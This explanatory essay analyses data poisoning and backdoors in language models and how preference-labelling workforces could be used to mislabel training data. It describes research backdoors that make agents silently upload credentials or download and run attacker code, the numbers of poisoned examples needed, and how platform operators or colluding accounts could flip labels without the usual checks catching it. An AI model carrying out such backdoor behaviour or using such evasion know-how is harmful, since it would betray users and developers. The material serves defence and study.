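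They offer faster learning as only one possible explanation. Another is that fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from larger models, but that couldn't account for the gibberish backdoor, because the pretrained models had no safety training to remove. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a smaller comparison that also fits faster learning. A backdoor became reliable with 15 poisoned examples in a 7-billion-parameter model and 23 in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, though each count was tested with only a few seeds.

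The two effects may not always cancel. In Souly and colleagues' runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor before the 7-billion and 13-billion ones, so learning did not simply speed up with size. An attacker might need fewer examples as models grow if larger models do learn faster and clean data weakens the poison only slightly, but the number could rise if clean data weakens the poison more over longer training runs.

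### Harder behaviours and later training

The figure of 250 documents comes only from the gibberish attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but says it does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated scheme for stealing data. Two experiments published in autumn 2026 tested backdoors in agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer.

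In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to upload a user's credentials, without mentioning it, once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend as the poisoned share of the data increased.

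This supports the view that the count matters more than the share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. But the threshold is about 25 times the roughly 30 examples that the formula gives for Llama. The behaviour was more elaborate, and the models and training methods differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the behaviour. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

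Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the backdoor needed clean examples to stay hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* took on the harder problem of planting a backdoor in pretraining that would survive everything the developer did afterwards. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put the models through clean fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, a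 more generous standard than a single try.

With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned and an ordinary-looking folder name as the trigger, the attack's final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, which supports the idea that larger models learn more from the same poison. The way the poison was written mattered at least as much, since the same amount of poison in another design reached only 3.2% in the largest model.

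The researchers then tried smaller amounts in the 4-billion-parameter model, using a rare string of characters as the trigger. The backdoor worked on 20% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, on 0.8% at a rate of 0.01%, and on 1.4% at a rate of 0.0005%. The smallest amount was 2,500 short documents totalling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that had reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. Each result comes from one training run, so the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. Even so, 250 documents looks like far too few for a backdoor that has to make an agent act after full training.

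Souly and colleagues tested a simple imitation of post-training, but not whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version. They took models that had the German-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that preference training on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. In both cases the later training directly concerned the planted behaviour. The backdoor in the command-line agent may have survived clean training because the trigger never appeared in that training, which therefore did little to weaken the response to it.

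The fixed-number result also does not extend to a general loss of quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's perplexity on clean text rises as a power of the poisoning rate.

The evidence does not yet cover the largest models, because the pretraining experiments stop at 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow. A training set of 15 trillion tokens with 250 poisoned documents would have an average of about 60 billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents, roughly 60 times the longest average gap in the runs where the poisoning worked.

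## The view that access and checking are the real limits

Even if 250 poisoned documents are enough, an attacker still has to get them into the training data. Anthropic, whose researchers helped run that experiment, argues that access was always the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker who could guarantee one poisoned web page a place in the training set could always add more poisoned text by making the page longer. Anthropic also thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the developer inspects the data and the trained model.

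NIST likewise calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The real cases it lists fit this explanation, since the systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them and attackers did not have to break in. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others uploaded near-copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, causing it to misclassify that family.

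Unlike the public, labellers already contribute to the developer's private data and choose the labels. According to NIST, researchers mostly study targeted poisoning by attackers who cannot choose labels, because the attack is so simple for those who can. Rando and Tramèr think it is reasonable to assume that a malicious annotator could control some fraction of a preference dataset, given how much of this data developers need and how hard it is to curate. On the third view, a labelling operation is therefore limited mainly by how well the client and the vendor check the work.

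If 250 poisoned examples have to reach training and reviewers remove nine in ten, the attacker has to submit 2,500, and each one is another chance for someone to notice the attack. A check that identifies the worker responsible helps more, because the client can then delete everything that person submitted.

### Tests of each worker

The first check is usually a qualification test. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text, rank model answers and write replies to sensitive prompts. They compared the candidates' flags and rankings with their own, and generally looked for at least 75% agreement. The labellers hired this way agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% for a second group from the same vendors who took no screening test, so the screening did not obviously make labels more consistent. The test also measures only whether people can label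 correctly, so a capable saboteur could pass it.

Gold questions test people while they work, since the worker doesn't know which tasks have known answers. If a worker mislabels a share m of items at random, the probability of failing at least one of n gold questions is

1 − (1 − m)^n

With 5% mislabelled and 50 gold questions, this is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

| Share mislabelled at random | 10 gold questions | 50 gold questions | 200 gold questions |
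|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one task in ten is a gold question, a worker who mislabels 5% of items will, on average, first fail a gold question at about the 20th. By then they will have completed roughly 180 real tasks and mislabelled about nine. A client who holds back each worker's output until enough gold results are in can discard those nine before they reach the model.

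Honest workers also make mistakes. One who gets 2% of items wrong has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 50 gold questions, so a client who dismissed people after a single failure would lose most of its careful workers. If it waited for three failures, it would dismiss only 8% of them, but catch only 46% of workers who get 5% of items wrong.

More gold questions separate the two groups better. With 500 gold questions and a limit of 17 failures, the client would catch roughly 96% of the workers with a 5% error rate and wrongly reject under 3% of the careful ones. But if one task in ten is a gold question, each worker would have completed 4,500 real tasks by the time they had answered all 500, and someone mislabelling 5% would have produced 225 wrong labels. That is slightly more than the 212 poisoned comparisons Rando and Tramèr used to corrupt a reward model.

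All these figures assume that the worker spreads the wrong labels at random. Suppose instead that 1% of the tasks concern one topic and the worker mislabels every one of them. If the client draws 50 gold questions from the same mix of topics, the chance that at least one falls on that topic is only about 40%. If the gold questions leave the topic out, the chance is zero, and the worker's record looks better than an honest colleague's. The client can add gold questions on topics that an attacker might target, and even one on the right topic would expose the worker. But the client has to guess the topic, and it is unlikely to guess the secret trigger of a backdoor.

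### Comparing workers with one another

In repeated labelling, a client who doesn't know the right answers can give the same item to several people and take the majority's answer. If three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time, or 99.1% with five people. If one of the three always gives the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 81% of the time.

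The client can also limit sabotage by assigning tasks at random. If malicious workers make up 5% of the pool, they will see only about 5% of the comparisons on any topic, so they cannot reverse what the model learns about it even if they flip every one. With three labels per comparison, they also need to supply at least two of them. The probability of this is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

If 5% of the pool were malicious and honest workers made no mistakes, collecting three labels per comparison would cut the number saboteurs could flip in a set of 40,000 from 2,000 to 290. If only 1% were malicious, the number would fall from 400 to 12. Whether 290 flips would still matter depends on whether an attack's effect is determined by the number of bad labels or their share of the set, which is disputed. They would make up less than 1% of the set, but some attacks have succeeded with fewer.

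This protection triples the cost of each comparison and depends on the workers being independent. It is much weaker if one organisation controls all three or can change their answers afterwards. Random assignment also gives little protection when workers write their own prompts, because they can then choose the topic.

Senior review is cheaper because an experienced person usually checks only a sample. Suppose a worker has mislabelled 50 of 1,000 items, and a reviewer checks a random 100 of the 1,000 and recognises 80% of the wrong labels among them. The reviewer will find only about four of the 50, but has a 98% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer corrects only the errors in the sample, about 46 wrong labels will remain. If the reviewer goes on to read the rest of that worker's output, they could remove most of those too.

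### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A simple majority vote gives every worker the same weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each worker's error rates and the true labels together. The method starts by treating the majority's answers as true. It then repeats two steps until the numbers stop changing:

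1. Estimate each worker's error rates by comparing their answers with the current estimate of the truth.
2. Recalculate the probability of each possible true label, giving more weight to workers with lower error rates.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each judge the same 1,000 comparisons, with this result:

| Votes | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 490 |
| Carl disagrees with Ana and Ben | 330 |
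| Ben disagrees with Ana and Carl | 90 |
| Ana disagrees with Ben and Carl | 90 |

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each possible answer is correct equally often and that a worker is equally likely to err in either direction. The full method estimates separate error rates for each true label. Judged against the majority's answers, Ana and Ben are each wrong 9% of the time and Carl is wrong 33% of the time.

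Now take the 330 comparisons on which Carl disagrees. The odds that Ana and Ben are right are

(0.91 × 0.91 × 0.33) / (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.67) ≈ 50 to 1

or about 98%. When Ben disagrees with Ana and Carl, the votes of Ana and Ben cancel out, because their error rates are the same. Only Carl's vote is left, so the majority is right with a probability of just 67%. The same is true when Ana disagrees with Ben and Carl. If all three agree, they are right about 99.5% of the time.

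These probabilities change the estimated error rates. Ana, for instance, is now expected to be wrong in 60.3 of the 90 comparisons where she alone disagrees, 29.7 of the 90 where Ben alone disagrees, 6.4 of those where Carl alone disagrees, and 2.4 of those where all three agree. That is about 99 errors in 1,000 comparisons, or 9.9%.

| Worker | Majority vote | After one repeat | After two repeats | Final estimate |
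|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9.0% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10% |
| Ben | 9.0% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10% |
| Carl | 33.0% | 38.5% | 39.7% | 40% |

The majority vote had overstated Carl's accuracy, because his own votes helped decide which answers counted as right. With the final error rates, the majority is right about 98% of the time when it outvotes Carl two to one, but only 60% of the time when Carl's vote decided the result. The client now knows which 180 comparisons to send to a reviewer.

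The method works well against crude sabotage. If a worker gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, it would estimate that rate and count each of their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. It works less well against a worker who is honest on every topic but one. Because it averages over all topics, it would give that worker nearly full weight on the topic where every label is wrong. The client could estimate a separate error rate for each topic, but only if workers had judged enough of the same items on that topic.

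Colluding workers cause a further problem. The votes in the example fit equally well if Ana and Ben err 90% of the time and Carl errs 60% of the time, which would make about 92% of the majority answers wrong. Starting from the majority's answers leads to the version in which most workers are usually right, which is sensible unless most of them are colluding. Gold questions can show which version is correct, since their answers do not depend on the workers.

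### When labellers disagree honestly

These checks work best when an item has a right answer, but preference comparisons often do not. The 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers gives an idea of the difficulty. If every comparison did have a right answer, and two workers were each right with probability p and erred independently, they would agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two equally accurate labellers agreed 73% of the time, each would be right about 84% of the time. Bai and colleagues' workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. By the same reasoning, the workers were right about 75% of the time if the researchers were equally accurate, or 63% if the researchers were always right.

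An honest worker who is right 84% of the time would fail about eight of 50 gold questions taken from ordinary comparisons. An equally able worker who deliberately flipped 5% of their answers would fail between nine and ten. To tell the two apart with no more than a 5% chance of error either way, the client would need about 1,400 gold questions per worker.

The usual remedy is to choose gold questions on which experts clearly agree, such as a comparison between a correct solution and a wrong one. An honest worker should get nearly all of them right, so failures are stronger evidence of dishonesty. But these questions don't test close comparisons, where a flipped label is hardest to distinguish from an honest opinion.

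Majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method also treat a minority opinion as an error. If seven people in ten prefer a blunt answer and three prefer a gentle one, neither group is wrong, but the estimated error rates would make the second group look like poor workers. This is a serious problem if the developer hired people to represent a range of views. Strictly enforcing agreement could push out honest workers along with dishonest ones.

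In Bai and colleagues' dataset, the person who wrote each prompt also judged the answers, so there was no vote and no second labeller to compare against. According to Rando and Tramèr, Bai and colleagues did not explore splitting the two jobs because they got good results with one annotator. Rando and Tramèr's attack assumes a labeller working under this kind of arrangement, where no other vote can overturn a flipped label.

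Some developers now collect more than one judgement per pair. NVIDIA's 2025 dataset has three to five, which would have made the same attack harder because the other annotators would have seen the same prompt and could have outvoted the attacker. But that dataset is open, and NVIDIA had reason to document how it was made. The companies behind the best-known chatbots do not publish enough to show whether they still rely on single labels, so one cannot infer their practice from either dataset.

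### What official texts require

None of the main official texts from the United States and Europe sets a pass rate for labellers. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks such as label flipping, is voluntary guidance. To reduce the risk of targeted poisoning, it suggests controlling access, cleaning and validating data, and recording where the data came from. It warns that cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and is less effective against stealthy attacks. It also describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack found after deployment back to the training examples responsible. A client that has recorded who labelled each example could then identify the worker.

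The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity do not apply yet. According to the Act's *Article 15*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate the training data. It leaves the choice of measures to the provider and does not mention labellers.

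General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under other provisions, including Article 55. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines Articles 15 and 55 and finds legal shortcomings in both.

The US-led guidance concentrates on tampering. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends cryptographic signatures for training data, and names RLHF data specifically. Under its recommendations, the original data should carry a signature, and anyone who revises it should sign the change. A ledger that allows additions but no deletions should record every change, so that no single party can alter the data undetected.

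This would make it much harder for a platform operator to change answers after workers submit them. If a worker submitted a false label, it would still carry a valid signature, but the client could trace it to them. Under the guidance, organisations that get data from outside suppliers should verify as far as possible that a dataset is free of malicious material before taking it in, and consider requiring a formal certificate that it contains no known compromised data. These measures are all optional, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

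China has the most detailed rules on data labelling itself. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) lists data poisoning among the problems it addresses. The regulator issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. It is a recommended national standard (GB/T 45674-2025), not a mandatory one.

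Under the standard, labellers must complete training and pass an exam before they start, and they must retrain periodically or when the rules change significantly. The organisation running the work divides people into labellers, reviewers, arbitrators and supervisors, and nobody may both label and review the same task. An arbitrator decides disputed labels, and supervisors check samples of everyone's work. The platform must log what each user does. When someone corrects a label, the record must include both versions, the people responsible and the times.

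The standard sets different checks for two kinds of label. "Functional" labels, which teach a model to do tasks, need a manual spot check in every batch. Inaccurate content must go back for relabelling, and a batch found to contain illegal or harmful information is void. "Safety" labels, which teach a model to respond safely, need approval from at least one reviewer for every item. If more than 5% of the safety labels fail the check, the whole batch is void. The standard also recommends that safety labels make up at least 3% of the data, with at least 200 for each type of risk.

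It sets no minimum size for spot checks. In a batch of 40,000 labels with 200 poisoned ones, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 39% chance of seeing at least one of the poisoned labels, while one who reads 1,000 has a chance of over 99%. The 5% rule for safety labels counts only the failures that reviewers recognise, so a reviewer looking for prohibited content could approve a wrong label that contains none. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of an earlier draft, explains that "safety" here also covers the censorship of content critical of Communist Party rule, so part of the checking is unrelated to sabotage.

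A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), repeats the main labelling rules for public AI services and supports those services' official registration. It also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, and bars them from using commercial training data if the supplier cannot vouch for its source, quality and safety. CSET writes in its introduction to the translation that it is unclear how far anyone could enforce the stricter measures, because competition in China's AI industry is fierce and new models are released rapidly.

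## Whether a labelling workforce can be turned to mislabelling

Checks on workers depend on the client knowing who is labelling the data, and on the workers being separate people. Recent reporting on the companies that sell labels to AI developers suggests that clients often can't be sure of either.

### A few vendors and a very large workforce

*Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, estimates that hundreds of thousands of remote workers train AI models for a few large companies. One of these, Scale AI, recruits through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Outlier hires worldwide and pays the customary rate in each country, so a worker in Canada can earn far more than one in Kenya for the same task.

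In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, a company that labelled data for Meta's rivals. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) cites reports that Google and Microsoft were backing away from Scale, though neither had confirmed it, and that OpenAI had been winding down its work there for months.

Some of that demand went to newer vendors that recruit experts. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter writes that AI laboratories now rely on firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing for specialised data. Mercor, founded in 2023, hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and bankers to produce training data. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, and investors valued it at $10 billion that October. Kannegieter reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or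 about $550 million a year.

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, four of the largest AI developers, have all bought data from Mercor, a young company. Mercor also wants to work for Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. It makes datasets to order, so a wrong label in one client's dataset need not reach another's. But the clients may depend on the same workers, managers and software.

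### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran it. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes.

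*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claim. According to court filings and the hackers' own statements, the data includes source code, a user database, recorded interviews and identity documents. It may also include the personal details of more than 40,000 contractors and customers.

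The theft may also have exposed the laboratories' labelling instructions and their criteria for selecting data. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much labelled data the hackers took. The total size of the stolen files doesn't help to answer this, because 40,000 comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers would take up only a few hundred megabytes.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that contractors and others had filed at least seven class actions by late April, and that Mercor disputes their claims. Investors seem to have been less worried. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was in talks to double its valuation, despite having lost Meta.

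All of these reports describe theft, and none mentions altered labels. Someone who can copy a database can't necessarily change it, and no one has said publicly whether the stolen keys would have allowed changes. The breach is therefore good evidence that one intrusion can expose several developers, but only indirect evidence that an intruder could corrupt their training data.

### How many labels an attacker can reach

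How much damage someone could do depends heavily on their role in the labelling operation. Suppose a client randomly assigns 40,000 comparisons to 1,000 accounts with equal workloads, and honest workers never make mistakes. The table shows how many comparisons an attacker could reverse if the client used either a single judgement per comparison or the majority of three. The last column covers a topic that makes up 1% of the set, or 400 comparisons.

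| What the attacker controls | Reversed with one judgement each | Reversed with three judgements each | Reversed on the topic, with three judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 account | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 accounts | 1,600 | about 185 | about 2 |
| 100 accounts | 4,000 | about 1,100 | about 11 |
| 200 accounts | 8,000 | about 4,150 | about 41 |
| The platform, or the only labelling model | 40,000 | 40,000 | 400 |

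Under majority voting, an attacker who doubles the number of accounts they control reverses roughly four times as many comparisons, because two of those accounts must label the same item to reverse its result. An attacker with a fifth of all accounts would reverse only about a tenth of the comparisons on the targeted topic, while the platform's operator could reverse all of them.

### Single workers and paid spam

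A single worker can have more influence than the table indicates, because some workers do much more than others. In the Anthropic dataset where about 20 workers produced 80% of the data, each supplied 4% on average. A worker with that share of 40,000 comparisons, judged once each, could mislabel 1,600. The client can limit this by capping each worker's share and collecting several judgements per item.

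The best-documented failure of quality control in the industry involves workers who wanted money. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by the business magazine *Inc.* into Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. Internal documents obtained by *Inc.* describe contributors flooding the programme with gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager who reviewed work on Remotasks said nobody verified that workers had the degrees clients asked for. The same manager recalled that Scale's staff once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team, and that the spammers spammed every task.

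Former contractors said many spammers got paid because there were too many to catch. Scale's spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, since Scale may have paid for bad work and then thrown it away. Neither account shows how much of the spam Google trained on.

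Nobody in Landymore's account was trying to change what Google's models learned, so this was fraud rather than sabotage. But a saboteur would have needed the same access as the spammers. If there were too few reviewers to remove obvious gibberish, they would probably have struggled even more with plausible wrong labels. Careful mislabelling takes the work that spammers are trying to avoid, however, so a large number of spammers doesn't imply that many people would be willing to do it.

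### Groups that agree on a wrong answer

Wrong labels do the most damage when they are all wrong in the same way. In 2009, members of the online collective Anonymous tried to supply such labels to reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated programs. The test also collected labels by showing each visitor one word with a known answer and one scanned word that software couldn't read. People's answers to the second word were used to help digitise books.

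The group was rigging a *Time* magazine poll, and reCAPTCHA had stopped its automated voting. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes the group's plan to deliberately mislabel words by typing the same obscene word for every unreadable one until the system accepted it as the right answer.

The group's attempt to make reCAPTCHA mislabel words failed. Luis von Ahn, who led the reCAPTCHA project, told Music Machinery that the system handled over 400 million tests a week and showed each word to several randomly chosen people. He compared this with the group's 200,000 entries and said it would have needed at least 100 times as many to have any effect. The reCAPTCHA team, in a reply to Scott C (2009) in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, said that typing the 200,000 by hand had taken hundreds of hours. The number of wrong words was probably lower than 200,000, because the group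 moved on to simply casting votes.

The attack was so weak because the group supplied a tiny share of the answers. Even if all 200,000 entries had contained the wrong word and arrived in one week, they would have made up only 0.05% of that week's answers. If three people saw each word and the majority decided, the group would have corrupted about 100 of the week's 133 million words. With 100 times as many entries, it would have corrupted nearly a million, because it would have been 100 times as likely to supply each of the two votes needed.

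That protection came from reCAPTCHA's enormous volume as well as from random assignment. A client that collects three judgements on each of 40,000 comparisons has only 120,000 judgements, fewer than the entries Anonymous typed. A group that got into such a project would have far fewer honest judgements to outvote.

Spammers have tried something similar on Gmail, where the filter can learn from users' reports that an email is "not spam". In the overview *Attacks against machine learning*, Google security researcher Bursztein (2018) says that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge numbers of their own emails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Like the Scale spammers, these groups were after money, but they wanted to change what the filter learned, which makes this sabotage. Bursztein does not say how many false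 reports there were or how far they shifted the filter.

He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. For example, if a user's second report counted half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, a thousand reports from one account would count as much as about seven and a half at full weight. He also suggests comparing each newly trained filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing the new one only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known examples.

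### One person behind many accounts

Limits on each account give attackers a reason to get more accounts. Bursztein writes that such limits have been a major cause of the black market in online accounts. There is now a black market in labelling accounts too.

AlgorithmWatch's reporters found people on Facebook buying and selling accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar companies. Most of the demand comes from differences in pay, because a worker in a low-wage country can earn more through an account registered in Europe or North America. Sometimes the account's owner hires the worker and keeps part of the money. One man in Kenya said the Canadian owner of the account he used paid him half of the earnings.

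One seller told the reporters that he obtained ten false accounts a day, in a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. That claim is hard to check, and some sellers cheat their customers. When the reporters paid $100 for an account, the seller demanded another $50 and never delivered the account.

The case most relevant to sabotage is that of a man who said he managed a team of labellers in Kenya and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If all 40 had worked on the project in the table above, he could have reversed about 185 comparisons despite majority voting. But the accounts might have been spread over many projects, and Outlier seems to have detected them.

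People who rent accounts also have a reason to label well. Another worker told the reporters that poor work leads to suspension, which would cost both him and the owner their income. The fraud is therefore about who does the work, and AlgorithmWatch found no one trying to corrupt a model. But account renting still weakens two of the client's defences. Three judgements on the same comparison may come from one person, and a client who catches a saboteur and deletes everything from one account may leave the other 39 accounts untouched.

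AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification, that it uses several layers of fraud detection, and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. One Outlier worker in Germany told the reporters that the company had started banning many more people. Better identity checks would limit this kind of control, as would looking for accounts that agree with each other too often, including on wrong answers.

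### Vendor staff and platform operators

A dishonest employee of a vendor can corrupt labels without doing any labelling. A reviewer who can overrule 50 of the 1,000 workers can alter as many labels as someone with 50 accounts. A manager who writes the instructions can affect every comparison on a topic, because honest workers would follow a false instruction. Majority voting would not help, since all three workers would have read the same instructions.

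Poor security could also give outsiders some of this control. In June 2025 *Business Insider* found that Scale was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs files that anyone with the link could open. Ticong says the 85 documents contained thousands of pages, including instructions and training data. At least seven were confidential manuals for improving Google's chatbot, then called Bard. Anyone could edit some of the files, but Ticong does not say which, and she reports no tampering. Outsiders could also see which workers Scale distrusted, because other files listed them by name with labels such as "cheating". Scale said that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

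A client can limit this risk by sending the instructions to workers itself and keeping its own gold questions secret from the vendor. If someone changed the instructions on a topic, honest workers would suddenly start failing the client's questions about it, all in the same way.

The operator of a platform can go further and alter labels after the workers have finished. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) simulates this with software that trains a model from a client's comparisons. When a client in the simulation tries to reduce hate speech, the software finds the relevant comparisons and reverses their labels. It leaves other comparisons unchanged, so clients working on other topics would see nothing unusual.

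They took 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data, a quarter of which (1,548) involved hate speech. They flipped the labels on between a quarter and all of the hate speech comparisons and trained two small reward models, based on the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on Anthropic's test comparisons.

| Comparisons flipped | Share of the whole set | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
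|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 387 | 6.25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 774 | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 1,161 | 18.75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 1,548 | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Even when every hate-speech comparison was reversed, accuracy fell by only 6.7 points in one model and 3.3 in the other. Honest labellers disagree so often that preference models rarely score very high, so a client who saw 63% accuracy and had no clean model for comparison would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

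Entezami and Naseh also found that the poisoned reward models gave higher scores to a set of texts related to hate speech. However, a higher average doesn't prove that a poisoned model prefers hateful text. Only the gap between two scores affects a reward model's loss, so two models trained separately can use different scales.

Their last experiment avoids this problem. They used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million parameters, and scored all the resulting answers with the clean reward model. Flipping 387 comparisons shifted the scores noticeably, usually downwards, but not in the same way for every model. The clean reward model was right only about two-thirds of the time, and no people rated the answers. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge the small scale and the need for human evaluation. They did not test the same number of randomly chosen flips,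 so the study can't show how much of the effect came from choosing the topic.

The experiment shows how little a platform operator would have to change. Checking the workers would not reveal the attack, because their answers were right when they submitted them. To detect it, the client would need to compare the training data with signed originals or have a sample relabelled elsewhere. The attacker might not have to run the platform, since Entezami and Naseh point out that someone could modify a free training library, one of which has had over 8 million downloads. TeamPCP did much the same to LiteLLM, although the code it inserted stole passwords and did not change labels.

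### Automated workers and labelling models

A program that operates a worker's account can label around the clock. If the client caps the number of tasks per account, an automated account can't produce more labels than a busy person could, but automation makes running 40 accounts much cheaper.

A more common problem may be that workers who appear honest all consult the same chatbot. So many of Scale's contributors submitted AI-generated text that supervisors were advised to check entries with a detection tool. If three workers who are each right 90% of the time judge independently, the majority is wrong on about 1,120 of 40,000 comparisons. If all three paste in answers from one chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong on 4,000. They also agree on every error, so no disagreement alerts a reviewer.

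When a developer replaces the workers with a single labelling model, any bias the model has on a topic affects every label on that topic, however many comparisons the developer produces. Relying on one model could also multiply the effect of an earlier attack. For example, an attacker might use a few hundred flipped comparisons to teach a labelling model to prefer the wrong answers on one topic. If that model then labelled 10 million comparisons, 1% of them on that topic, it would produce about 100,000 wrong labels. This example is hypothetical, and each step could fail.

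A labelling model is easier to audit than a person in one respect, because a developer can keep a fixed copy of it and run it again on the same items, or on new gold questions about any topic that later looks suspicious. The developer can also have a second model label a sample, though this helps less if both models learned from similar data or one learned from the other's answers. People whose judgement doesn't rely on either model still need to write and check the gold questions.

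### Why someone might do it

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of labellers deliberately poisoning a major language model. The Scale and Outlier cases involved fraud, Mercor suffered a theft, and the two clear attempts at sabotage targeted a spam filter and a word-recognition system. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such poisoning has never happened, because developers publish little about the labels they reject, and nobody can tell from a wrong label alone why someone chose it.

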